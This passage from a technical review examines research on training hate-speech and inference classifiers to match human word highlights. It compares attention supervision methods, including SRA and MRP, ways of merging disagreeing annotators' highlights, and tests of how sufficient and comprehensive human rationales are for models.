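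|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Attention | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| BiRNN | LIME | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

The recurrent network's attention came to match the highlights much better, but it did not become more faithful, since comprehensiveness barely changed and sufficiency got slightly worse.

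Oddly, BERT's attention matched human highlights less closely after training that rewarded matching them. Too much weight on the attention loss is unlikely to be the cause, since Mathew and colleagues found that raising this weight, λ, improved plausibility. One possible reason is that the scores average all 12 heads in the last layer, while the training may have supervised only some of them. Mathew and colleagues tuned the number of supervised heads, trying 1, 6 and 12, and any unsupervised heads could have hidden the effect.

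### Masked Rationale Prediction

*Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) points out a flaw in the reference that Mathew and colleagues used. If annotators highlight every word of a hateful post, every word gets the same weight, just as in the reference for a normal post. This matters most for implicit hate, where people tend to highlight much of the text.

Their alternative, Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP), trains BERT in two stages and never supervises its attention directly. In the first stage, each word is labeled 1 if most annotators marked it and 0 otherwise, and every word in a normal post is labeled 0. The model receives all the words but only half of these labels, and predicts the rest. In the Eastbridge post, it might receive the labels for "vermin" (1) and "are" (0) and have to predict the label for "filthy". In the second stage, the model learns to classify posts without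 receiving any word labels.

With LIME explanations, the model trained to match human highlights did better than ordinary BERT on every explanation score. AUPRC rose from 0.747 to 0.792 and comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.483, while sufficiency improved from 0.008 to −0.012. With attention-based explanations, the results were mixed, and AUPRC fell from 0.778 to 0.745.

Kim and colleagues also included a control, a BERT model trained in the first stage to predict hidden words in the same posts. Its comprehensiveness with LIME was 0.434, no better than ordinary BERT's, so extra training on the posts doesn't explain that gain. But its sufficiency was better than MRP's, at −0.055.

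### Supervised Rational Attention

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) returned to supervising attention directly. Its method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains one of BERT's 144 attention heads to match the highlights. Each word has a reference value of 1 if at least half the annotators marked it and 0 otherwise. The attention loss, which is not applied to normal posts, is the average squared difference between these values and the head's attention weights.

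The attention weights add up to 1, so they can't match a reference that assigns 1 to several words. If the reference marks "filthy" and "vermin", the closest the weights can get is 0.5 on each. The loss still falls as the model moves its attention onto the marked words and divides it equally among them.

SRA reached a token F1 of 0.651 and an IOU F1 of 0.539, compared with an IOU F1 of 0.222 for the best of Mathew and colleagues' models. Its AUPRC was 0.753, slightly below that of ordinary BERT, so SRA improved the selection of whole phrases more than the ranking of words.

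Eilertsen and colleagues then varied the weight on the attention loss, which they call α. Here are some of their results:

| α | IOU F1 | Token F1 | F1 for labels | Subgroup AUC (a measure of bias, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

A weight of only 0.05 raised IOU F1 from almost zero to 0.397. The starting score is lower than the 0.130 for ordinary BERT in HateXplain, probably because it comes from a single head and there was no particular reason for that head to resemble human highlights.

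The choice of head hardly mattered. Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the training with each of the 12 heads in the same layer, and IOU F1 was always between 0.528 and 0.551. Supervising the average of all the heads in a layer gave similar results for each of the last six layers.

### Attention on e-SNLI and restaurant reviews

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of making attention more plausible in recurrent networks. They used e-SNLI, HateXplain and Yelp-Hat, a set of restaurant reviews with highlights. Each method adds its own term to the loss:

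- Regularisation rewards the network for concentrating its attention on few words, without using any reference.
- Semi-supervision uses a reference made by a simple rule, which keeps mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives. In e-SNLI, 73% of the words people highlighted are of these kinds.
- Supervision uses the human highlights.

Regularisation and supervision improved agreement with human highlights on all three datasets, but regularisation was easy to overdo. Too much of it lowered the network's F1 score for e-SNLI labels from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one example the network attended only to "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis.

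Semi-supervision helped little on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful or harmless depending on context. On the restaurant reviews, it could produce better agreement with human highlights than training on those highlights did. The rule did use some human input for reviews and hate speech, where it weighted each word by how often annotators had highlighted it. Even so, a model can evidently learn to produce plausible highlights from a reference that nobody gave as the reason for a particular label.

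On e-SNLI, training the network to match human highlights made it worse at predicting labels. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the instruction not to highlight repeated words, which is plausible. In the pair about the children on the rug, a network needs to match "children" and "rug" across the two sentences, but highlights that leave out such words train it to rely on other words.

They also found that attention was less plausible in networks with more layers, whichever method they used. In early experiments with models like BERT, they saw little hope of finding a single head whose attention would give plausible explanations. SRA trains such a head instead of searching for one.

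### What agreement shows after training

If a model was trained only on labels, its agreement with human highlights is some evidence of which words it relies on. It had no access to the highlights during training, so if its attention falls on the highlighted words, they were probably useful for predicting the label. If training rewards agreement directly, the model's attention will tend to match the highlights whether or not it relies on those words.

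Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on the words people marked. Suppose also that, among models trained only on labels, 60% of those that rely on these words show high agreement with the human highlights, as do 20% of those that don't. High agreement then raises the probability to 75% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)). If attention supervision increases the two figures to 95% and 90%, high agreement raises it only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but agreement is weaker evidence whenever training makes it likely whether or not the model relies on the marked words.

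Training attention to match human highlights may change what the model bases its predictions on, because attention is part of how the network makes them. If training moves the weights onto highlighted words such as "filthy vermin", the network takes more information from those positions. But each weight applies to a representation that already contains information from the surrounding words, and BERT has many other heads that the training can leave unchanged, so the model may still rely on words outside the highlight.

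If supervision changed the reasons for a model's predictions, methods other than attention should also show the change. They showed little of it for the recurrent network in HateXplain, where the AUPRC of attention rose by 0.198 but that of LIME, which the training did not target, rose by only 0.035. LIME's comprehensiveness also rose by 0.035, so the model may have come to rely slightly more on the marked words, but far less than its attention suggests.

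SRA's comprehensiveness (0.417) is slightly worse than ordinary BERT's (0.447), but its sufficiency is better (−0.013 against 0.057). Eilertsen and colleagues did not report either measure for the different values of α, so their results don't show whether faithfulness rose along with agreement.

They also tested SRA on HateBRXplain, a set of Portuguese Instagram comments, using a Portuguese version of BERT. SRA's token F1 was 0.745, compared with 0.670 for LIME applied to the same kind of model without supervision. But its comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME. The LIME figures come from another study, and LIME has an advantage on this measure, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, SRA's explanations seem to have left out much more of what the model used, even though they matched the human highlights better.

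Eilertsen and colleagues describe a friendly English message containing a reclaimed slur, which the model correctly labelled as normal. The supervised head put more than 99% of its attention on the slur. The researchers suggest that supervision may help models recognise when a group is using such a word about itself. But a slur on its own is not a reason to call a message normal. The head more likely learned to find words that annotators tend to mark, and did so even when the model labelled the message as normal.

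*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) provides an even clearer test, because the model being explained does not change. Mihaila trained a separate network, ExpNet, that uses the attention weights in BERT's last layer to predict which words people would highlight. ExpNet has only 417 adjustable numbers, compared with BERT's 110 million. Its training data consisted of film reviews and sentences with grammatical errors, mostly with highlights generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did not include HateXplain.

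On HateXplain, ExpNet had a token F1 of 0.473, while the best of 13 existing explanation methods scored 0.396. BERT based its predictions on the same things throughout, so the higher score can't mean that BERT was reasoning more like a person. ExpNet might still be better at detecting what BERT relied on, since its only input is attention weights and it can't just memorise a list of slurs. But Mihaila measured only agreement with human highlights, so there is no evidence either way. Mihaila accepts that the explanations are "aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and are not ground truth.

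MRP is the best evidence for the view that training on highlights can change what a model bases its predictions on. It does not train the explanation that is later scored, and its LIME explanations improved in both agreement with human highlights and faithfulness. The gains were modest, though, and Kim and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

### Bias against targeted groups

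Training on highlights may make a classifier fairer, even if it doesn't make its explanations more faithful. Mathew and colleagues measured fairness partly with subgroup AUC, which is how well a model separates normal posts from hateful or offensive ones when both mention the same group. With attention supervision, BERT's combined score for ten groups rose from 0.762 to 0.807, and the recurrent network's rose from 0.653 to 0.691.

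Mathew and colleagues write that supervised models did better on all their bias measures, but their table shows that the recurrent network did worse on one of them, separating normal posts that mention a group from abusive posts that don't (0.662 to 0.636). BERT improved on this measure, from 0.709 to 0.745. Supervision also made both models slightly more accurate.

MRP did better still, with a subgroup AUC of 0.815. But the control model, which was trained to predict hidden words without any highlights, reached 0.790, so about half of the improvement over ordinary BERT may have come from the extra training.

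The gains in fairness don't seem to depend on agreement with people. In HateXplain, BERT became less biased while its attention agreed less with the highlights. With SRA, agreement rose sharply but subgroup AUC stayed at about 0.71. One possible explanation is that Mathew and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also gave the model a reference for normal posts, with equal weights or all zeros, while SRA did not. Bias might fall because the model learns that nothing in a harmless post, including the name of a group, deserves special attention. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

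### Language models and recent variants

Most of this research still uses BERT and similar models, which classify text but do not write it. In 2026, Muscato and colleagues retrained MRP and SRA with references that preserve disagreement between annotators, but left larger language models to future work.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) is an exception, though its language models are small. Kamp et al. supervised attention in BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two text-generating models, Pythia (160 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million). They used 14 versions of six tasks, including e-SNLI and HateXplain, and measured whether this improved label prediction.

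Average performance improved in about half the cases, but often by so little that it could have been chance. By Kamp and colleagues' test of consistency, only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task clearly benefited, including 5 with BERT, 3 with Pythia and none with GPT-Neo. Even these figures are uncertain, because each combination had only three training runs. The most striking gain was in recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

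Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that supervised attention in a much larger model, Llama-2-7b. The training rewarded the model for doing well on measures of faithfulness such as sufficiency, not for matching human highlights. This makes agreement with people a fairer test, but sufficiency has the same problem that agreement has in SRA, because the model was trained to do well on it.

Other recent work changes whose highlights the model learns from, or how it uses them. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) applies SRA's approach to Portuguese posts in which experts marked the words that express moral judgements, such as those about harm or loyalty. *Less Is Moral* (2026) trains a component to predict which words people would mark as moral evidence, then blends its predictions with the model's own attention. The model learns how much to rely on each.

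*X-MuTeST* (2026) instead combines the words its method identifies as important to a hate-speech classifier with words chosen by a separate language model, Llama 3.1. This could easily make the explanation more convincing to people. But Llama's choices reflect its own reading of the post, so the classifier may have ignored the words Llama adds.

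## When annotators highlight different words in the same post

In HateXplain, annotators often highlighted different words in the same post. Muscato and colleagues tested whether the way researchers merge those highlights matters. They retrained MRP and SRA, two methods that teach a model to match human highlights, on HateXplain and HateBRXplain. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Portuguese comments from Brazilian political accounts, half of them offensive.

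### How far the highlights agree

| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| People who highlighted each post | 2 or 3 crowdworkers | 2 experts |
| Krippendorff's alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for highlights | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Average IOU of two people's highlights | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Mathew and colleagues had reported a slightly higher alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain's labels. Muscato and colleagues don't explain the difference, but both figures are far below the usual standard of 0.8.

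Oddly, HateXplain's annotators seem to agree more about reasons than about labels. This is probably because they highlighted only posts that most people had already labelled hateful or offensive, so the agreement figure for highlights leaves out many of the posts that divided them most. The two alphas for HateBRXplain may not be comparable either. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a study of cultural bias in hate-speech datasets, reports that three annotators labelled each comment in the original Portuguese collection. Two people highlighted each comment.

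HateXplain annotators marked five or six words per post, so an IOU of 0.35 means that two annotators marked about eight different words between them, including about three that both marked. If each had picked five words at random from a post of average length, they would have shared about one, for an IOU of about 0.12.

Mathew and colleagues report a higher overlap, 0.54, but also a much higher figure for random marking, 0.36. They probably averaged the overlap for marked words with the overlap for unmarked words, which is always high because people leave most of a post unmarked. The same calculation turns the other paper's overlap of 0.35 into about 0.55, and its 0.12 for random marking into about 0.38. So the two papers probably found the same level of agreement, and 0.35 describes it better.

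An IOU of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52. SRA's token F1 on HateXplain is 0.651, so the model matches the merged reference better than one annotator typically matches another. Merging removes some of each person's quirks, which makes the result easier to predict than any individual's highlights, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model understands hate speech better than people do. On HateBRXplain, two people's highlights have a token F1 of about 0.80 with each other, and SRA scores lower, at 0.745.

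### One sentence, three references

Suppose three people mark the words that justify calling this restaurant review negative: "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us all evening." The table shows every word that at least one of them marked.

| | soup | was | cold | waiter | ignored | us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
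| Annotator 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority reference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Union reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

The majority reference keeps words that most annotators marked, the union keeps words that at least one annotator marked, and the graded reference records the share of annotators who marked each word.

A model that highlights "cold" and "ignored us" has a token F1 of 1 against the majority reference. Against the union, its precision is still 1 but its recall is 3/6, so its token F1 is 0.67. A second model that highlights "soup was cold" and "waiter ignored us" gets 0.67 against the majority and 1 against the union, so changing the merging rule changes both models' scores and which model scores higher.

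Muscato and colleagues use graded references for AUPRC to check whether the model ranks words in line with the share of annotators who marked them, but they don't give a formula for this version of the measure.

Papers on HateXplain combine annotators' highlights in different ways. Eilertsen and colleagues keep the words that at least half the annotators marked, while *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* scores models against all the words that any annotator marked. Its best token F1 of 0.60 therefore can't be compared with the 0.651 that Eilertsen and colleagues report for SRA.

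### Results with different references

Muscato and colleagues trained models on majority, union and graded references, and on a "random" reference made by sampling words. The table shows how well SRA then agreed with people. For the graded reference, the table includes two versions trained with different loss functions.

| SRA's training reference | HateXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
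|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded, "soft loss" | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

They conclude that softer references generally do better, counting the union and random references as softer along with the graded ones. The HateXplain results give this some support, since a softer reference scores best on each measure. But on HateBRXplain the majority reference scores best on all three measures, by a very large margin on IOU F1.

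The results for MRP on HateXplain are also mixed. Graded references raised its IOU F1 from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435. Some of the rise in IOU F1 may come from the calculation, because the formula in the paper's appendix has no threshold for a match.

The random reference has the highest IOU F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, which would be surprising if its words were sampled from the whole post. Muscato and colleagues say only that they sampled words randomly, not which words they sampled from or how many they took. A model that had learned nothing about people's highlights could get a token F1 of about 0.38 by marking every word. The random-reference model got 0.635, so if they scored it against human highlights, the sampled words must have come mostly from those that people had marked.

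In that case, a model can still learn from the random reference what sort of words people mark. The random reference isn't obviously softer than the majority reference, since it drops words regardless of how many people chose them. Its lead in IOU F1 is also small. Eilertsen and colleagues got 0.572 with ordinary majority references, just by giving the attention loss more weight.

### Why the comparison is unreliable

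The majority scores that Muscato and colleagues report for SRA seem to come from the results Eilertsen and colleagues had already published. On HateXplain, all seven scores that appear in both papers are identical, as are the token F1, IOU F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on HateBRXplain. Eilertsen and colleagues averaged their scores over five training runs, while Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, and a new run would almost never reproduce five-run averages to three decimal places. MRP's majority scores on HateXplain also match published ones.

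The baseline was copied from an earlier paper, as is normal, so the majority reference has older results from other people's code, while the softer references have new results from single runs. The graded versions also learned from the split of annotators' labels instead of the majority label, and they used different loss functions. For HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues also preferred to extract attention by averaging over all the words in the post instead of using only the marker at the start. If only the new models were scored against graded highlights, even the rise in AUPRC from 0.753 to 0.798 may partly reflect the change in scoring.

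HateBRXplain has a more basic problem because it has only two annotators. Under Eilertsen and colleagues' rule of "at least 50%", a word counts if either annotator marked it, so the majority reference is the same as the union. Yet the reported IOU F1 scores for the two references are 0.716 and 0.321. If both papers applied this rule, the scores differ by almost 0.4 even though the reference is the same. A stricter rule, requiring more than half, would keep only the words that both annotators marked, but Muscato and colleagues mention only a threshold of 0.5. HateBRXplain is therefore poor evidence that majority references are better, just as HateXplain is poor evidence that they are worse.

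The two graded versions also suggest that some detail of the implementation, or chance, may matter more than the choice of reference. "Soft loss" probably means soft cross-entropy, one of the losses that Muscato and colleagues list. For a fixed reference, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so the two versions should train nearly the same model. On HateXplain, though, their IOU F1 scores are 0.372 and 0.530.

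Their significance tests compare measures rather than references, so they don't settle the question. One, for example, is for a difference between models' token F1 and AUPRC scores. A proper test would involve training the same model several times on each reference, with everything else held constant, and scoring every version against all the references.

There is better evidence that soft training helps a model predict how annotators' *labels* divide. On HateBRXplain, the average distance between SRA's predicted split and the annotators' actual split fell from 0.061 to 0.048. On HateXplain it fell from 0.180 to 0.118, but the version trained on union highlights and ordinary majority labels reached 0.124, so most of that improvement may not come from soft training.

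### Different readings of the same post

In one HateXplain post that Muscato and colleagues discuss, the writer calls people who favour illegal immigration and Islamic refugees idiots, liberals and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hateful and one labelled it offensive. In their table, the annotator who chose "offensive" was the only one to highlight "idiot". That might be a slip, or the annotator may have read the post as mainly insulting political opponents, not attacking immigrants. HateXplain doesn't record who made which highlight, so it is uncertain which highlights go with which label.

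The majority reference for this post has six words, and the SRA model trained on majority references highlighted exactly those six. The model trained on graded references highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked. Each model has a token F1 of 1 against the reference it matches and 0.8 against the other, much as in the restaurant example.

Muscato and colleagues think the longer highlight better captures the diversity of human reasons. It includes all the words that any annotator highlighted, but it combines reasons for two labels without showing which reason supports which label. The model's predicted labels fit the annotators' choices less well. It gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hateful" 0.3, although two of the three annotators had chosen "hateful".

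People also disagree when asked to rate highlights directly. Muscato and colleagues had five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rate the graded model's highlights on 40 posts, and report low agreement. One post was a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts and bringing sandwiches. The five plausibility ratings for its highlights, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The joke depends on a stereotype it doesn't state, so people could reasonably disagree about whether words such as "bring" and "real women" explain what is wrong with it.

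### Whose reasons the reference records

Some differences between annotators may be related to their backgrounds. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited Black, Latino and white annotators in two age groups, under 36 and over 37. They labeled sentences from two sentiment datasets or answered commonsense questions from CoS-E, and highlighted the words that supported their choices. After exclusions, 744 people remained, and each had annotated about ten items.

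Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only where all six groups had chosen the same label, because people who disagree about a label give different reasons. This left between 152 and 209 items per dataset. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's. On the sentiment tasks, young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar.

They then compared the highlights with explanations of 16 language models' predictions. The explanations generally matched the highlights of older or white annotators best, but the differences were modest. With one explanation method, the average token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Groups differed little on the commonsense questions. Larger models were not fairer, and in most comparisons their explanations agreed less with people's highlights.

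Only one person from each group marked each item, and in one dataset each group had just 26 people, so a few people with unusual habits could have shifted a group's result. The study is still good evidence that people who agree on a label may have different reasons for it, even for film reviews.

Annotators' backgrounds could well matter more for hate speech, where some may recognise a coded insult that others miss. Muscato and colleagues argue that relying on a single majority view risks silencing the people best placed to identify subtle harm. But merging highlights differently can recover only the reasons that someone recorded. If one of three annotators recognises an insult and the other two label the post normal, HateXplain collects no highlights for that post. A graded reference can't help in that case, or when none of the three understood the insult.

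It is also hard to tell whose views the existing references represent. Mathew and colleagues don't report their crowdworkers' age or ethnicity. *From Languages to Geographies* describes the annotators of the original Portuguese collection as highly educated Brazilians. Their expertise may make their judgements more consistent, but these annotators don't necessarily represent the people the comments attack.

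### Mistakes and real disagreements

Annotators' highlights can overlap little even when their reasons are the same. In the restaurant review, "cold" and "soup was cold" give the same reason at different lengths, yet their IOU is only 0.33. Better instructions about how much to mark would reduce this variation without suppressing anyone's opinion.

Careless marking is harder to separate from a minority view, because a graded reference gives both the same weight. If one of three people marks a word, it gets 0.33 whether that person marked it by accident or after careful thought. Researchers could ask people to mark the same posts again some weeks later, since a considered mark would usually recur and an accidental one probably would not. They could also show annotators each other's highlights and ask whether they accept them as reasons. Neither Mathew and colleagues nor Muscato and colleagues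 report such a test.

Using a model to find labelling errors is risky. Eilertsen and colleagues analysed SRA's predictions and identified 335 HateXplain test posts whose labels seemed inconsistent. Removing those posts raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814, but IOU F1 only from 0.539 to 0.561. The accuracy figures imply that the model had disagreed with the official label on nearly nine in ten of the removed posts, so removing them was bound to raise its accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases may be legitimate disagreements.

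### The case for a single reference

A majority reference filters out most accidental highlights. Suppose each of three people has a 5% chance of marking any given irrelevant word, and a post has 18 such words. The union will contain about 2.6 of them on average, while the majority reference will contain any in only about one post in eight. But the majority reference also filters out real reasons that only a minority would mark. If a third of all people would mark a word, at least two of three annotators will mark it only about 26% of the time.

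Graded references avoid this all-or-nothing choice, but with three annotators they are very rough. A word that half of all people would mark has a one in eight chance of getting no marks and the same chance of getting three. A score of 0.33 or 0.67 is therefore weak evidence of how widely people share a reason. Using 20 annotators per post would make graded references much more attractive, but also far more expensive.

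A moderator also has to make one decision about a post, usually under one policy. If the policy defines which groups it protects, it is more useful to judge an explanation by whether it identifies an attack on one of them than by how many crowdworkers would have marked each word. *HateXScore* takes this approach for written explanations and lets users set the protected groups to fit their policy. The policy may be wrong, but people can read it and argue with it, which is difficult with an average of three annotators' highlights.

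For comparing models, it is probably most sensible at present to use a majority reference with a stated rule for ties, and to report separate scores for each annotator where the data allow it. In the restaurant example, the model that highlights "cold" and "ignored us" has token F1 scores of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.75 against the three people. The model that highlights all six words gets 0.50, 0.80 and 0.91. It matches the third annotator very well and the first rather badly, but neither the majority nor the union score would show this.

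## Do human highlights contain what a model needs?

Researchers who score a model's explanation against human highlights assume that people marked the right words. Carton and colleagues checked this assumption by evaluating human highlights as if a machine had produced them. They took rationales from six datasets, removed either the highlighted words or everything else, and measured how a model's confidence changed. The human rationales often did badly on this test.

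The six datasets were e-SNLI, FEVER, film reviews, reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC), short extracts from film reviews (SST) and Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks (WikiAttack). Only 1,049 of the nearly 116,000 Wikipedia comments have human highlights. In SST, people rated the sentiment of each phrase but gave no reasons, so Carton and colleagues used a rule to turn the most strongly rated phrases into highlights.

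### Bounded and normalised scores

ERASER's sufficiency score is a fall in confidence, so low scores are good. Carton and colleagues subtract the fall from 1, so that high scores are good, and they count any rise in confidence as no change:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))

comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x without r))

As before, m is the model's confidence in its predicted label and r is the rationale. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a good rationale should score high on both.

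Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on the full text and 0.60 on the highlighted words alone. Sufficiency is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65, which sounds respectable. But if the model's confidence is 0.50 when it sees no text at all, the highlighted words have added very little. Carton and colleagues therefore use the empty input as a baseline:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of r − sufficiency of empty input) / (1 − sufficiency of empty input)

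normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of r / (m(x) − m(empty input))

The sufficiency of the empty input is 1 − 0.45, or 0.55, so normalised sufficiency is (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.22. The full text adds 0.45 to the model's confidence compared with the empty input, and the highlighted words alone add 0.10. If confidence is 0.70 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.25, or 0.56 after normalisation.

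Normalisation matters most when a model has a default answer. For example, nobody highlighted anything in one harmless Wikipedia comment, which says only that something makes sense and wishes the reader well. The empty rationale still has a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when given no text. Its normalised sufficiency is 0, which is more sensible but doesn't mean the annotator made a mistake, since there was no attack to highlight.

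The normalised scores can also be misleading when a model is never very confident. The full text then adds little to the baseline, and dividing by that small difference can turn a tiny change into a high score. Carton and colleagues found this with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, whose confidence on SST was often between 0.5 and 0.7.

### The same highlights, different models

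Carton and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), an LSTM (an older type of neural network), and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets.

Much of the difference in sufficiency between weaker and better models comes from confidence, so the scores alone don't show that better models have less use for human reasons. Suppose the highlighted words alone raise a model's confidence half as much as the full text does. If the full text raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.95, sufficiency is about 0.78. If it raises a less confident model's confidence from 0.50 to only 0.60, sufficiency is 0.95. Normalised sufficiency is 0.5 for both. When Carton and colleagues normalised their scores, the weaker models largely lost their advantage.

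RoBERTa's comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 and was highest on e-SNLI. The simpler classifiers scored much lower. These scores are better than they look, because a model choosing between two labels loses only 0.45 when its confidence falls from 0.95 to an even guess.

Some differences between labels also came from the model. In FEVER, removing the evidence reduced RoBERTa's confidence more for refuted claims than for supported ones. This gap mostly disappeared after normalisation, so it more likely came from the model's tendency to answer "supports" by default than from people picking better evidence when refuting claims. The scores can also change during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after about one pass through the data, but the sufficiency of FEVER's highlights kept fluctuating.

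For FEVER, Carton and colleagues counted the claim as part of the rationale. RoBERTa can label most of these claims without any evidence, so a good sufficiency score may come largely from the claim. Using the claim alone as the baseline, instead of an empty input, would better test what the evidence adds.

More recent models also differ from one another. Kamp and colleagues measured the sufficiency of human highlights for BERT and three other small models on datasets including e-SNLI and HateXplain. BERT's confidence generally fell when it was given only the highlighted words, while ModernBERT's more often stayed the same or rose. Kamp and colleagues argue that sufficiency measures how much the rest of the text matters, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

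Kamp and colleagues found no tendency for models to do better on items with highly sufficient highlights, although they had expected one. Some models were most likely to label an item correctly when the text outside the highlights mattered most. This may be partly a result of the calculation, which uses the probability of the correct label. If a model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2 on the full text, that probability can't fall by more than 0.2 when the model sees only the highlights, so the largest falls nearly always come from items the model got right.

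### Training on the highlights alone

A model can become less confident without getting more answers wrong, so Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on highlights, and trained and tested on highlights.

In four of the six datasets, the model was more accurate on highlights than on the full text in at least one of the two tests. MultiRC's and SST's highlights had almost the same sufficiency (0.85 for MultiRC), but showing the model only the highlights raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. Retraining the model on highlights helped in four datasets, most clearly in e-SNLI, where it had done much worse on highlights before retraining.

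Carton and colleagues find this promising for using human rationales in training. For e-SNLI, though, the gain may come partly from the ban on highlighting premise words in neutral pairs. A model trained on highlights can recognise a neutral pair by its empty premise, without reading the hypothesis. WikiAttack's harmless comments can be recognised in a similar way because people highlighted very little in them, but its highlights did not improve accuracy, possibly because so few comments had them.

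*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison using 99,125 highlights from cancer pathology reports. Specialists had marked the text that showed where in the body the cancer began. The highlights averaged 14 words, in reports of nearly 600 words. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on full reports for each kind of training data.

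| Training text | Standard model | Model with an extra attention mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports with the highlights removed | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Highlights only | 0.801 | 0.780 |

Removing the highlights made almost no difference, probably because the rest of a long report contains many other clues to the cancer's location. Metzner and colleagues conclude that a passage can be crucial to a person without being equally important to a model. But models trained on the highlights alone still classified about four in five reports correctly, even though they had trained on fragments of about 14 words and were tested on whole reports.

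### Redundant words and words that need each other

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't penalise irrelevant words in a highlight, so Carton and colleagues also removed words from each highlight at random, 5% at a time, and plotted both normalised scores as the highlight shrank. They call these plots fidelity curves. Comprehensiveness changes too because each word removed from the highlight goes back into the rest of the text.

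| What the highlight is like | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Concise: each word is informative by itself | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant: several words give the same information | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Dependent: the words work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

For example, suppose someone highlights "superb" and "delightful" in a film review, and either word alone is enough to show that the review is positive. Highlighting only "delightful" would still be sufficient, but the model could also label the review from the rest of the text, which would now include "superb".

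*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) quotes an e-SNLI pair in which the premise has five children playing soccer and the hypothesis has ten children playing. The human highlight is "five" and "ten", and the contradiction depends on both numbers. Without "ten", the highlight no longer shows a contradiction. Adding "ten" to the unhighlighted text doesn't help the model either, because "five" is still missing.

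The curves mostly fit these examples. Highlights in the film reviews, SST and WikiAttack were redundant, while those in e-SNLI and MultiRC depended on one another. For FEVER, both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues interpret this as a sign of irrelevant words, but according to their own table, it should mean the highlights were concise.

### A poor rationale or a poor test

A low score can mean that the annotator left something out, but it can also result from a problem with the model or the test. Carton and colleagues give examples of both.

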